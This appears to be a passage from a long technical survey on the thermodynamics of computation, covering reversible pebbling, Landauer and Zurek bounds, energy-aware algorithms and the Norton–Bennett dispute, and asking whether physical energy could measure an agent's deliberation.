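| Remove 2 | 1, 4 |
| Remove 1 | 4 |

The machine never holds more than three checkpoints. It first reaches the halfway point, then goes from there to the end, and then repeats the first half to remove the halfway checkpoint. Each half follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Doubling the length therefore triples the number of moves but requires only one more pebble, so eight segments take 27 moves and four pebbles.

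Splitting each stretch into k parts instead of two takes fewer moves but more memory. With n levels of splitting, the scheme covers kⁿ segments in (2k − 1)ⁿ moves and needs n(k − 1) + 1 pebbles. The table shows four ways to cover 1,048,576 segments.

| Parts per level | Levels | Moves | Most checkpoints held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 billion | 21 |
| 32 | 4 | 15.8 million | 125 |
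| 1,024 | 2 | 4.2 million | 2,047 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 2.1 million | 1,048,576 |

The scheme simulates an ordinary computation with t steps and s bits of memory in time proportional to t^(1+ε) and memory proportional to s log t. Increasing k, the number of parts per level, can make ε as small as desired, but it also multiplies the memory by a constant that grows very quickly. With two parts per level, the time grows as t^1.585.

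No strategy uses fewer pebbles than the two-part version, but some are faster with the same number. *The Exact Growth Rate of Space-Optimal Reversible Pebbling on Chains* (Yokoyama, 2026) proves that with the minimum number of pebbles, the shortest possible time grows as the 1.3317th power of the length. For eight segments and four pebbles, the recursive formula used in the paper gives 25 moves, compared with 27 for Bennett's scheme. The faster strategy saves two moves on the first trip to the halfway point by using a pebble that Bennett's scheme leaves idle.

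According to Condon and colleagues, it was still unknown in October 2026 whether every program has a reversible version that limits this overhead to a constant factor in both time and memory. A method from 1997 needs only about as much memory as the original program, but its running time can be exponential in the size of that memory. The machine keeps no history, so it explores every path that could have led to each state. Frank and Ammer compare this to finding the exit of a maze by keeping one hand on the wall.

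Evidence suggests that some programs need more time or memory when made reversible. Frank and Ammer constructed an oracle, a black box that answers certain questions in one step, and gave both ordinary and reversible machines access to it. With this oracle, ordinary machines can solve some problems within limits of time and memory that no reversible machine can meet. This does not prove the same for machines without oracles. Bennett notes that reversible methods for many tasks, such as solving differential equations numerically, need no extra time or memory.

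A machine short of memory can also erase some checkpoints instead of uncomputing them. Vitányi shows that each additional checkpoint of memory saved this way roughly doubles the number of checkpoints that must be erased. The minimum heat this method can produce for a given computation therefore depends on the machine's spare memory as well as on the program.

### Inputs that have to be kept

The halving machine finished with both 45 and 5 in its memory. It could not have kept only the 5, because every number from 40 to 47 gives 5, and a reversible machine cannot end in the same state for different inputs. In general, a reversible machine turns an input x into the pair x and f(x), where f(x) is the output.

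The machine must spend energy to erase the stored input if it later needs the space. If it divides a series of random numbers between 0 and 63, overwriting each one with the next, it erases six bits per number, or three if the procedure uses the stored answer. The ordinary machine discarded only three bits, so reversible computing saves nothing here. Reversible computing saves energy when the intermediate results are much larger than the input, as in a long search. The output takes up space too, and the machine must eventually erase it or repeat the computation to uncompute it.

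If no two inputs give the same output, a reversible machine can in principle dispose of the input. It first produces the input and output together, then runs a program for the inverse function to make a second copy of the input from the output. It uses the second copy to cancel the first, then retraces the steps of the inverse program, leaving only the output. Bennett described this procedure in seven stages in 1973. The procedure is practical only if the inverse function is also easy to compute.

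Cryptography relies on functions that seem to be one-way, meaning easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example. The product determines the primes, but finding them from it appears to be far harder than multiplying them. If an efficient reversible machine could replace the primes with their product and leave nothing else behind, running it backwards would find the primes just as efficiently. One-way functions, if they exist, therefore have no efficient reversible program that replaces the input with the output. Conversely, according to *One-way permutations, computational asymmetry and distortion* (2007), if a function that gives different inputs different outputs is easy for ordinary machines to compute but has no such reversible program, then one-way functions exist.

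A reversible machine that keeps its input does not threaten cryptography, because running it backwards requires the input as well as the product. The result means that the minimum heat physics allows for a computation can be unattainable in practice. Replacing the primes with their product loses no information, so that minimum is zero, but any efficient machine has to either store the primes or erase them, and erasing them releases heat.

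### Searching a million plans for the price of 20 bits

Suppose an agent has to find the best of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) plans using an ordinary machine that erases a million random bits while scoring each one. The search erases about 10¹² bits, which releases 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ joules of heat at the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin.

A reversible machine could do the same search as follows:

1. It computes the score of each plan in turn with a history, copies the score into a list and retraces. If each score has 32 bits, the complete list takes up 4 megabytes.
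2. It searches the list for the highest score, again keeping a history, and copies the number of the winning plan to the output. A number between 0 and 1,048,575 takes 20 bits.
3. It retraces the search of the list. Then it computes every score a second time, uses it to cancel the copy in the list, and retraces.

The machine has run the scoring program four times per plan, twice forwards and twice backwards, and has erased nothing. Its memory now contains the original description of the problem and a 20-bit answer. When the agent no longer needs the answer, erasing the 20 bits releases at least 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The machine could avoid even this by repeating the search to uncompute the answer.

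| Search | Least heat, ordinary machine | Most the reversible machine need release |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ plans | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ J | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| 2²¹ plans | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ J | 6.0 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| 2²⁰ plans, ten times as many steps per score | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ J | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ J |

As a measure of deliberation, the physical minimum energy fails three of the four tests. Some computation requires no energy, because the minimum for scoring a plan is zero. More computation need not require more energy, since scoring each plan ten times as thoroughly adds nothing to the minimum and doubling the number of plans adds only one bit. The minimum for the same search also differs by a factor of about 50 billion between the two machines. The reversible machine's working memory is blank again at the end, so it has not moved the energy use elsewhere or postponed it.

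These figures are for machines that run arbitrarily slowly. A Brownian computer that runs at a finite speed releases some heat at every step. If scoring takes one step per bit that the ordinary machine would erase, the reversible search takes about 4 × 10¹² steps, and a push of 0.001 kT per step releases 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. An energy meter on this machine would show more heat for every extra plan it scored. With a thousandth of the push, however, the machine would do the same search a thousand times more slowly and release a thousandth of the heat.

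## Theories in which energy counts information discarded, not steps taken (1989–2023)

A reversible machine can search a million plans and release no more heat than is needed to erase its 20-bit answer. From 1989 onwards, physicists and computer scientists generalized this result into formal measures of the energy a computation requires. These measures depend on how much information the computation discards or changes, not on how many steps it takes.

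### The information that the output does not hold

Landauer's minimum depends on how probable each input is, so it gives no figure for a single run on one input. Wojciech Zurek, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, used Kolmogorov complexity to provide one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print x. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer also has y.

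Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, contrasts the string 01010101010101010101, which is just "ten 01's", with 10011010010110110010, which has no obvious description shorter than itself. Some strings that look random do have short descriptions. For example, a short program generates the binary digits of √2. But most strings cannot be compressed much. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can shrink by more than 10 bits. No program can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x, for every x, but the length of any compressed copy of x gives an upper limit.

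In a second paper that year, Zurek argued that a computer that turns x into y must obey

heat ≥ kT ln 2 × K(x|y)

*Generalized Zurek's bound* (Kolchinsky, 2023) states that this bound holds up to a constant that depends on the machine but not on x or y. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* (Li and Vitányi, 1996) gives the reason. A reversible machine that starts with x ends with y and some leftover bits. Running it backwards recovers x from y and the leftovers, so there must be at least K(x|y) leftover bits. To finish with y alone, the machine has to erase them. In the division of 45 by eight, the leftovers were the three bits recording "odd, even, odd".

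Jobs rank very differently under the bound than under a count of steps. Suppose one machine deletes a megabyte of random data, and another runs a 1,000-bit program that takes a trillion steps to produce the first eight million binary digits of π.

| Job | Steps | Information lost | Least heat at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a random megabyte | 8 million | 8 million bits | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ J |
| Run the program, then keep only its output | 1 trillion | at most 1,000 bits | at most 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J |
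| Run the program and keep it too | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |

The minimum energy for the deletion is at least 8,000 times that for the trillion-step calculation. A program of the same length that ran a thousand times longer would have the same limit of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

Zurek later joined four computer scientists and physicists to include the information that a computation takes in. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) presents their results, first announced in 1993. If an output y contains information missing from the input x, the machine needs extra bits at the start, for instance as a program. A reversible machine can get from x to y by taking in about K(y|x) bits and discarding about K(x|y), and they prove that no machine can do this with fewer of either.

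The sum of these numbers is the total number of irreversible bit operations, and their difference gives the net heat, because taking in random bits is the reverse of erasing them. A machine that lets n blank bits become random in a controlled way can turn up to n × kT ln 2 of heat from its surroundings into work.

| Change | Bits discarded | Bits taken in | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
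| Random megabyte to zeros | 8 million | 0 | 8 million | 8 million |
| Zeros to random megabyte | 0 | 8 million | 8 million | −8 million |
| Random megabyte to an unrelated one | 8 million | 8 million | 16 million | 0 |

The difference is nearly equal to K(x) − K(y), which Bennett and colleagues propose as the proper measure of the work needed to turn x into y by the most efficient process. They compare it to melting ice, where each molecule gains about 3.8 bits of entropy when ice at 0 °C becomes water, however the ice melts. Because K(x) − K(y) also depends only on the start and end states, it does not measure how much computation happened in between.

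### Computing more in order to erase less

Reaching these minimums takes computation. Bennett and colleagues imagine a demon that must clear a memory full of digits of π. Erasing them blindly releases kT ln 2 of heat per bit. But if the demon recognizes the digits, it can generate a second copy from a short program, use one copy to cancel the other, run the generation in reverse to remove the remaining copy, and erase only the program. For the megabyte of digits in the example above, this reduces the heat from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules to at most 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸.

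Li and Vitányi studied how much energy a machine can save in this way. In their accounting, reversible steps are free, and each bit that the machine irreversibly takes in or erases costs one unit. To clear an n-bit string x, the machine proceeds as follows:

1. It runs every program shorter than x for up to t steps each, and finds the shortest one that prints x.
2. It copies that program and retraces the search, which clears everything else.
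3. It uses the program to produce a second copy of x, cancels the original against it and retraces.
4. It erases the program.

The search takes on the order of 2ⁿ × t steps. A larger t may reveal a shorter program, which leaves fewer bits to erase. Li and Vitányi prove that for every sufficiently large n, some n-bit string has about ½√n increasing time limits, each of which reduces the number of erasures needed. For a string of a million bits, there are about 500 such limits, and each saves roughly 2,000 erasures, or 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Even the shortest limit is 2^1,000,000 steps, so no physical machine could run long enough to achieve these savings.

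Bennett and colleagues point out that this trade is poor compared with ordinary physical processes. When ice melts, the wasted entropy falls in inverse proportion to the time allowed, but the length of the shortest program a machine can find for a string approaches the true minimum so slowly that no program can calculate how long to wait.

Adding memory reduces erasures much more efficiently. Li and Vitányi calculate that a reversible machine with room for k fewer checkpoints than it needs has to erase at most 2^(k+2) − 1 checkpoints, which is 127 if it is five short and 4,095 if it is ten short.

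An energy penalty relies on longer computation using more energy, and these trades reverse that relationship. If an agent is penalized only for erasing bits, it can reduce the penalty by computing for longer, so the penalty encourages some kinds of computation.

### Energy as a third resource for algorithms

Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by the time and memory it needs. Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, added energy as a third measure. An operation with |D| possible inputs and |R| possible outputs costs

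energy = log₂(|D|/|R|) bits

AND has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so it counts as discarding 1 bit. NOT counts as discarding nothing, and overwriting a 64-bit word counts as discarding 64 bits. Every program must also return its memory to the original state, apart from a copy of the output. This way of counting bits is only approximate because it ignores how probable each input and output is. An AND gate with random inputs actually discards 1.19 bits.

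Demaine and colleagues observe that without reversible operations, energy would be proportional to time. In their model, a program that performs t operations on words of w bits can discard anywhere from 0 to t × w bits. A trillion operations on 64-bit words could therefore have a Landauer minimum anywhere from 0 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ joules.

Under this rule, the minimum energy needed to sort a list doesn't depend on the sorting method. A list of 1,000 different items can start in any of 1000! orders, all of which lead to the same sorted list. Any program that replaces the original list with the sorted one must therefore discard at least log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8,530, which takes at least 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, takes about 9,000 comparisons, while bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, can take 499,500. The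 minimum energy is the same for both, and it falls to zero if the program keeps a record of the original order.

Demaine and colleagues designed new versions of well-known algorithms for more complicated tasks. Two of these find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm repeatedly updates a table of distances, and the matrix method repeatedly combines such tables. The figures below come from applying their formulas to 1,000 points and 64-bit words, ignoring constant factors.

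| Algorithm | Operations | Memory (words) | Energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floyd–Warshall, ordinary | 1 billion | 1 million | 64 billion |
| Floyd–Warshall, reversible | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0 |
| Matrix method, ordinary | 10 billion | 1 million | 640 billion |
| Matrix method, partly reversible | 10 billion | 1 million | 640 million |
| Matrix method, reversible | 10 billion | 10 million | 0 |

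The partly reversible matrix method erases a thousandth as many bits as the ordinary method and needs no more memory. No one could tell from the program's energy use alone whether it had performed ten billion operations or none.

*Toward an Energy Efficient Language and Compiler for (Partially) Reversible Algorithms* (Tyagi, Lynch and Demaine, 2016) describes a programming language called Eel that lets programmers choose, for each block of code, whether to erase old values or save them. The instruction "add 1 to x" is reversible, so it counts as using no energy, but "set x to 1" destroys the old value of x unless the programmer marks it for logging. The program then saves the old value, as Bennett's history tape does, until a later command restores it. Logging an ordinary if-statement takes one bit, and logging a loop that runs l times takes about log₂ l bits.

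Demaine and colleagues call their energy cost "a fundamental and useful measure", but acknowledge that computers waste energy in many other ways. They offer it as a guide to designing efficient algorithms and as a reason for manufacturers to build reversible hardware.

### Turing machines whose heat does not depend on running time

In *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019) objected that the early arguments for Zurek's bound counted erased physical bits without considering how probable their values were. They rebuilt the theory on stochastic thermodynamics, a modern branch of physics that tracks the heat and entropy of individual runs of a process.

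They start from a rule about which amounts of heat are possible. Let Q(x) be the average heat a machine releases when it starts with input x. The laws of thermodynamics allow any Q for which, for every output y, the sum of e^(−Q(x)/kT) over all inputs x that lead to y is at most 1.

Erasing one bit maps two inputs to the same output. If Q is the heat released for an input, the values of e^(−Q/kT) for the two inputs can sum to at most 1. A machine can therefore release kT ln 2 for each input (½ + ½ = 1), or 0.105 kT for a 0 and 2.303 kT for a 1 (0.9 + 0.1 = 1). The designer can reduce the heat released for one input by increasing it for the other, which explains why Zurek's bound had to include a constant that depends on the machine.

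Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the rule to two designs for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They optimize one design for programs made of random bits. Up to a constant, it releases

heat = kT ln 2 × (length of the program − K(output))

This machine releases more heat when a program is longer than necessary. If a 1,000-bit program is the shortest that produces some output, a 5,000-bit program for the same output releases about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules more. Two programs with the same length and output release the same heat, even if one finishes in a second and the other takes a century.

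Measuring the heat would still give a lower limit on the number of steps this machine had taken, but no upper limit. The machine needs at least one step to read each bit of its program, so the number of steps is at least the heat divided by kT ln 2.

Their other design releases kT ln 2 × K(x|y) of heat, as in Zurek's formula. Up to a constant, it releases no more heat on any input than any machine whose heat a program could predict. In both designs, the least heat needed to produce an output stays below a fixed constant, however long or complex the output is. The Zurek-style machine achieves this with the program "print y", which is useful only to someone who already has y. The result therefore doesn't count the work of finding y.

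The constant can be large, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert show with three machines that clear a long random string x. A general-purpose eraser works on every string and releases the full heat for x. A modified eraser swaps the heat released for x with the much smaller heat released for a string of zeros. A third machine exchanges x with the string of zeros and leaves every other string alone, so it is logically reversible and need not release any heat. The last two machines avoid the full heat only because their designs include x.

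Kolchinsky turned this into a general trade-off:

heat/(kT ln 2) + noise + complexity of the machine ≥ K(x|y)

All the terms are in bits, and the inequality again holds up to a constant. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that predicts the machine's behaviour. The noise is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that x leads to y. A device that only scrambles n bits has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of leaving them all at zero, and when that happens the noise term accounts for the n bits.

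Running time is missing from all these formulas partly because Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat a whole computation as one change from input to output. They note that this does not distinguish a machine that works step by step from a lookup table. They leave the effect of the number of steps to future research, much of which measures entropy production instead.

### Charging an agent for departing from its default

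Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs*, applied similar mathematics to an agent that chooses between actions. A perfectly rational agent in standard decision theory picks the action with the highest expected utility and ignores the effort of finding it. Ortega and Braun's agent instead chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximize

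Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a))

Here U(a) is the utility of action a, or how good its result is. The default policy p₀(a) gives the probability that the agent would take action a without deliberating. The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy in *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (Wolpert, 2019). The divergence is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as the new policy moves away from it. The factor 1/β is the amount of utility subtracted for each natural unit of divergence.

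The best policy has a simple form:

p*(a) = p₀(a)e^(βU(a))/Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a)e^(βU(a))

We can see why by solving this equation for U(a) and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes (1/β) ln Z minus 1/β times the divergence of p from p*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*.

Suppose an agent has three options, A, B and C, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. By default it picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Let each bit of information subtract one unit of utility, so that β = ln 2 and e^(βU) = 2^U. Multiplying the default probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 by 1, 2 and 4 gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 2, gives the best policy.

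| Policy | A | B | C | Expected utility | Divergence | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 bits | 0.75 |
| Best policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 bits | 1.00 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 bits | 0 |

The agent becomes more likely to choose C but does not always choose it, because certainty carries a penalty of two units and gains only 1.25 over the default. If the penalty falls to a tenth of a unit per bit, the agent picks C 99.9% of the time. With no penalty it becomes a standard utility maximizer, and with a very high penalty it never leaves its default.

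Ortega and Braun present this as a theory of bounded rationality (decision-making with limited resources) and relate it to experiments in which people violate expected utility theory. The theory is linked to physics because changing a system from its resting distribution p₀ to p takes work of at least kT times the divergence between the two.

That work depends on the divergence, not on how much the agent searched. If an agent starts with 1,024 equally likely options and settles on one, the divergence is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The corresponding work is 10kT ln 2, about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 kelvin, whether the agent performed a thousand evaluations or a trillion. If the agent spends a year comparing the options, finds them equally good and still gives each the same probability, the divergence and the work are both zero.

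The divergence does rise with effort for one simple method, in which an agent draws options at random from its default until it hits the right one. At a divergence of 10 bits, this takes 2^10, or 1,024, draws on average. But doubling the number of draws adds only one bit, and the formula does not include the effort of evaluating each draw.

The energy involved is also far too small for a realistic penalty to change the agent's behavior noticeably. With λ at one millionth per joule, one bit of divergence would reduce utility by 2.9 × 10⁻²⁷ units, and the agent would behave almost exactly like a strict maximizer. A penalty of one unit per bit, as in the example, would require a λ of 3.5 × 10²⁰ per joule.

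### Remembering what does not help prediction

An agent also carries information from one moment to the next. Susanne Still, David Sivak, Anthony Bell and Gavin Crooks (2012), in *Thermodynamics of prediction*, studied a system whose state responds to a changing signal and so retains some information about it. When the signal changes from one value to the next, the system wastes work equal to

wasted work = kT × (I_mem − I_pred)

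I_mem is the information that the system's state holds about the signal's current value, and I_pred is the information that the same state holds about the next value, both measured in nats.

The reason is the same as in Szilard's engine, where a record of the molecule's position can be used to extract kT ln 2 of work as long as it still matches that position. When the signal changes, a memory of its old value matches the new value less well, so the memory can be used to extract less work.

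For example, suppose a signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and keeps its value from one step to the next nine times in ten. A memory that records the signal perfectly holds 1 bit about the current value but only 0.53 bits about the next. The other 0.47 bits waste 0.325 kT at each step, or 1.35 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The waste would be zero if the signal never changed, and kT ln 2 if each value were independent of the last.

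Still and her colleagues conclude that any system that keeps a memory of its surroundings and runs as energy-efficiently as possible must be predictive. Their formula measures how much useless information an agent retains about its surroundings. An agent that kept only predictive information could reason from it for a trillion steps without increasing that amount.

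## The dispute over whether every step costs energy, and the experiments (1998–2026)

If Landauer and Bennett are right, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information but not for computing without erasing it. Norton (2013), in *All Shook Up*, rejects this and argues that a computer with molecule-sized parts must create entropy in every step it completes, whatever the step does to the data. The minimum energy would then grow with the number of steps, as Landauer supposed in 1961, and energy would measure deliberation far better than the theory of reversible computing suggests.

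### Whether Landauer's principle explains anything

Norton's criticism of the field began with a narrower point, in the history of Maxwell's demon that he and Earman published in 1998 and 1999. They posed a dilemma for anyone who uses Landauer's principle to explain why the demon fails. If we assume that the demon and everything it touches obey the second law, the demon fails for that reason alone, and Landauer's principle only restates the assumption. Without this assumption, the explanation needs a new principle about information that does not rest on the second law, and Earman and Norton had not seen one.

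In his 2003 reply, Bennett called this the objection of greatest merit and largely accepted it, agreeing that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He defended the principle as a teaching aid, because people who first hear of the demon want to know exactly why it fails, and several great physicists had wrongly supposed that every act of measuring, copying or calculating must dissipate about kT. The concession does not change the minimum for erasure, since few people doubt the second law. For an energy meter, it matters whether the second law implies that minimum and whether it implies anything more.

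Norton also doubts the usual proofs. A bit can be stored as a molecule in a box with a partition, where left means 0 and right means 1. The partition confines the molecule to half the box both before and after erasure. In his view, erasing the bit therefore moves the molecule without compressing anything, and an observer's ignorance of which half it is in adds no thermodynamic entropy. He argues that textbook erasures release heat because they begin by removing the partition. The molecule then spreads through the whole box without doing any work, which creates k ln 2 of entropy, and pushing it back into one half transfers that entropy to the surroundings as heat.

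As an alternative, Norton suggests removing and reinserting the partition until a measurement finds the molecule on the left, which takes two tries on average. None of these actions needs any work if thermal fluctuations are ignored. One objection is that each measurement leaves a record that the device must later erase. Norton replies that nobody has shown that every molecular device has to keep such a record.

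Bennett had already answered a similar proposal from Earman and Norton, who described a demon that has a two-state memory and follows a short program. The demon finds the molecule on the left or the right and jumps to the matching subroutine, which extracts the work, sets the memory back to "left" and returns to the first instruction. Each subroutine is reversible by itself, because it always starts with the memory in the same state. But the first instruction has two possible predecessors. The information about the molecule has moved from the memory into the demon's place in the program, and the demon loses it when the two branches rejoin. Bennett attributes the missing kT ln 2 to this loss.

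The repeated-partition scheme has the same feature. The device must end in the same state, ready for the next bit, whether it succeeds on its first try or its fifth. Under the laws of mechanics, different states cannot merge unless the difference between them is transferred outside the device.

Bennett used a mechanical example to show where it goes. The philosopher Orly Shenker had described a gear that, with a single turn, brings a sliding key back to the middle from either the left or the right. Any real gear has some slack, so the key can rattle within a small range. At some point as the gear turns, the barrier between the left and right ranges disappears, and the key suddenly has twice as much room. This is a free expansion, like a gas leaking into an empty chamber. The gear then has to do work to squeeze the key's range back to its original size.

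Norton and Bennett agree that such an expansion happens in ordinary erasures, but they disagree about how much entropy it creates. Norton thinks it always creates k ln 2, while Bennett thinks it does so only if the bit had a known value. If the bit started out random, Bennett argues, the expansion creates no entropy because the bit already had it.

### Norton's argument that completing a step costs energy

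The argument that matters more for measuring computation concerns thermal fluctuations, the random motion that all small objects share with their surroundings. Norton introduces it with Szilard's engine, in which a single molecule slowly pushes out a piston. The theory treats this expansion as thermodynamically reversible, so the piston's weight must almost exactly balance the gas pressure throughout.

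One molecule exerts very little force, so the piston has to be extremely light. A piston of weight Mg balances the gas at a height of kT/Mg. But a piston that light has noticeable thermal motion. Even without the gas, this motion would lift it to an average height of kT/Mg, and its height would vary around that average by the same amount. The piston therefore bounces through the whole cylinder instead of rising gently. The energy of the gas also varies, by about 1.2 kT, while the slow expansion is supposed to transfer only 0.69 kT of heat.

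The general argument has three steps:

1. In a thermodynamically reversible process, the total free energy F is the same at every stage, because any difference would push the process in one direction.
2. For a system at temperature T, the probability of finding it at a given stage is proportional to e^(−F/kT).
3. All stages are therefore equally probable. A process that has just begun is as likely to jump to the end as to stay where it is, and a finished one is as likely to jump back to the beginning.

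To make the end more likely than the beginning, the process must create entropy ΔS:

(probability of the end)/(probability of the beginning) = e^(ΔS/k)

If the designer wants this ratio, the odds of completion, to have a particular value, then

ΔS ≥ k ln(odds)

Most of the examples in the table come from Norton's *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2013). The last column is the entropy multiplied by a temperature of 300 kelvin.

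| Odds of completion | Entropy created | Energy lost at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.69k | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 20 to 1 | 3k | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| 22,026 to 1 | 10k | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| 72 billion to 1 | 25k | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |

The top row is the Landauer limit. If a step creates only k ln 2 of entropy, the system is only twice as likely to be in the step's final state as in its initial state, which is too unreliable for a computer. Cooling the machine reduces the energy lost but not the entropy created.

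These are minimums, and simple devices need much more. Norton works through the case of a single electric charge that sends a signal by travelling along a channel. Without an electric field, thermal motion makes the charge equally likely to be anywhere in the channel. A uniform field makes its energy fall steadily towards the far end. If the channel is divided into ten equal segments and the energy falls by ε across each, the probability that the charge is in the last segment is about 1 − e^(−ε/kT) once ε is a few times kT. For a probability of 0.999, ε must be 6.9 kT. The charge falls through nine segments from the first to the last, so it releases 62 kT.

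| Probability of being in the last segment | Fall per segment | Entropy created | Least possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.0 kT | 27k | 2.9k |
| 0.99 | 4.6 kT | 41k | 4.6k |
| 0.999 | 6.9 kT | 62k | 6.9k |

The uniform field uses nine times the minimum energy because the charge can linger in the segments between the two ends. Reaching the minimum requires a high energy barrier in the middle, so that the charge is almost always at one end or the other and crosses only when a rare fluctuation carries it over.

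None of this shows up in everyday machines. Norton compares a molecule threaded on a one-metre wire with a bead of five grams. The molecule moves at about 157 metres per second at room temperature, so within moments it could be anywhere on the wire. At its thermal speed, the bead would need 35 years to cover a metre even if it never turned back. Lowering one end of the wire by 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about a ten-millionth of the radius of a hydrogen atom, would put the bead in the last tenth of the wire with a probability of 0.999.

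### What a minimum per step would mean for a long search

A computer that takes many steps needs better odds of success at each one. To keep the chance of any failure in a trillion steps to about 1%, each step needs odds of about 10¹⁴ to 1, which takes 32 kT per step. At 300 kelvin, the trillion steps would use at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ joules, about 46 times the Landauer limit for erasing a trillion random bits.

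This would overturn the comparison between ordinary and reversible computers. In the search of 2²⁰ plans, the ordinary machine erases about 10¹² bits and the reversible one takes about 4 × 10¹² steps. If both have a 1% chance of failure and the ordinary machine takes one step per bit, the ordinary machine would need at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ joules and the reversible one at least 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ joules, about four times as much. Every step would require energy, and scoring twice as many plans would slightly more than double either minimum.

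Even so, energy would be a coarser measure than a count of logical operations. Norton's formula gives the minimum entropy for one coordinated change in a whole system, however many parts change. If a single clock mechanism moves a million gates forward together, the minimum applies once to the whole step, not once per gate. A designer could therefore reduce the minimum energy per operation by doing more operations in parallel.

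Norton also allows a possible exception for machines that do not complete their steps one at a time. He accepts that inventive engineering might make a computation of any complexity count as a single step in his argument, although he thinks nobody has achieved this. The candidate is Bennett's Brownian computer, which moves randomly back and forth along its chain of states and only has to be in the final state when someone reads the answer.

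### Replies that average over the fluctuations

In 2003, ten years before Norton's papers on fluctuations, Bennett replied to the claim that every operation dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. He thought that explicit models of reversible computers, such as the colliding-ball machine and the Brownian computer, had largely refuted it. He also described a clocked Brownian machine, in which a large outside mechanism slowly turns a control, such as a crank, while the other parts jiggle freely within the limits the control sets. In a fully Brownian machine, a weak spring drives the control instead. Both kinds can dissipate arbitrarily little energy per step if they run slowly enough.

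Norton's main objection to the clocked machines is that they leave out the crank that drives them. Anything that moves a molecule by tiny, balanced forces is itself subject to thermal motion, and he counts the entropy needed to keep it moving in the right direction. He thinks replacing the light piston with a heavy, slow block does not help. At room temperature, a one-kilogram block has a thermal speed of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second. If it moves more slowly than that, fluctuations can reverse it, and if it moves faster, something had to push it out of equilibrium.

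The dispute also affects the proofs of Landauer's principle. In 2007 James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell, Anthony Short and Berry Groisman offered a proof that uses Szilard's engine as an accounting device. For a single bit it runs as follows:

1. Start with a memory set to 0 and a box containing one molecule. Insert a partition in the middle of the box.
2. Set the memory to 0 or 1 to match the side that the molecule is on.
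3. Use the memory to choose which way the gas should expand. The expansion turns kT ln 2 of heat into work and restores the gas to its original state.
4. Erase the memory.

Everything is now as it was at the start. If the erasure released less than kT ln 2 of heat on average, the cycle would, on average, turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. The third step is the weak point because it relies on the slow expansion of a one-molecule gas, which Norton considers impossible. Ladyman and Katie Robertson defended this approach in 2014 in *Going Round in Circles*, arguing that Norton had not established his result, though they admitted that assuming nearly lossless processes at molecular scale was a concern.

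Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, set out to remove the concern. His proof does not assume that any process is reversible or that fluctuations are small. For each input i, let δ_i be the entropy that an operation wastes beyond what any later process could recover. If the operation takes n distinguishable inputs to the same output, then

e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) + … + e^(−δₙ/k) ≤ 1

This has the same form as the rule Kolchinsky and Wolpert used for Turing machines, so an operation that wastes very little on one input must waste more on another.

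The result does not rule out that the dissipation Norton describes far exceeds Landauer's. Myrvold points out that if moving a bit from one state to another and back always dissipates more than k ln 2, the inequality no longer shows that erasure dissipates anything extra. He therefore also argues that slow processes can come arbitrarily close to reversible, even for a single molecule. The relevant quantities are averages. The heat released may vary widely from run to run, but if it varies by 1.2 kT, the average over 10,000 independent runs varies by only about 0.012 kT. Szilard made a similar point in the 1920s when he compared nature to a casino, where a gambler can sometimes win but no system guarantees a profit.

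Myrvold's example replaces the piston with an electric field. The box contains one charged particle, which is to the left of a central partition, apart from a small probability that it is on the right.

1. The field increases slowly until it would hold the particle on the left with the same probability even without the partition.
2. The operator removes the partition, which changes nothing, because the field alone now gives the particle the same distribution.
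3. The field decreases slowly to zero, and the particle spreads through the box.

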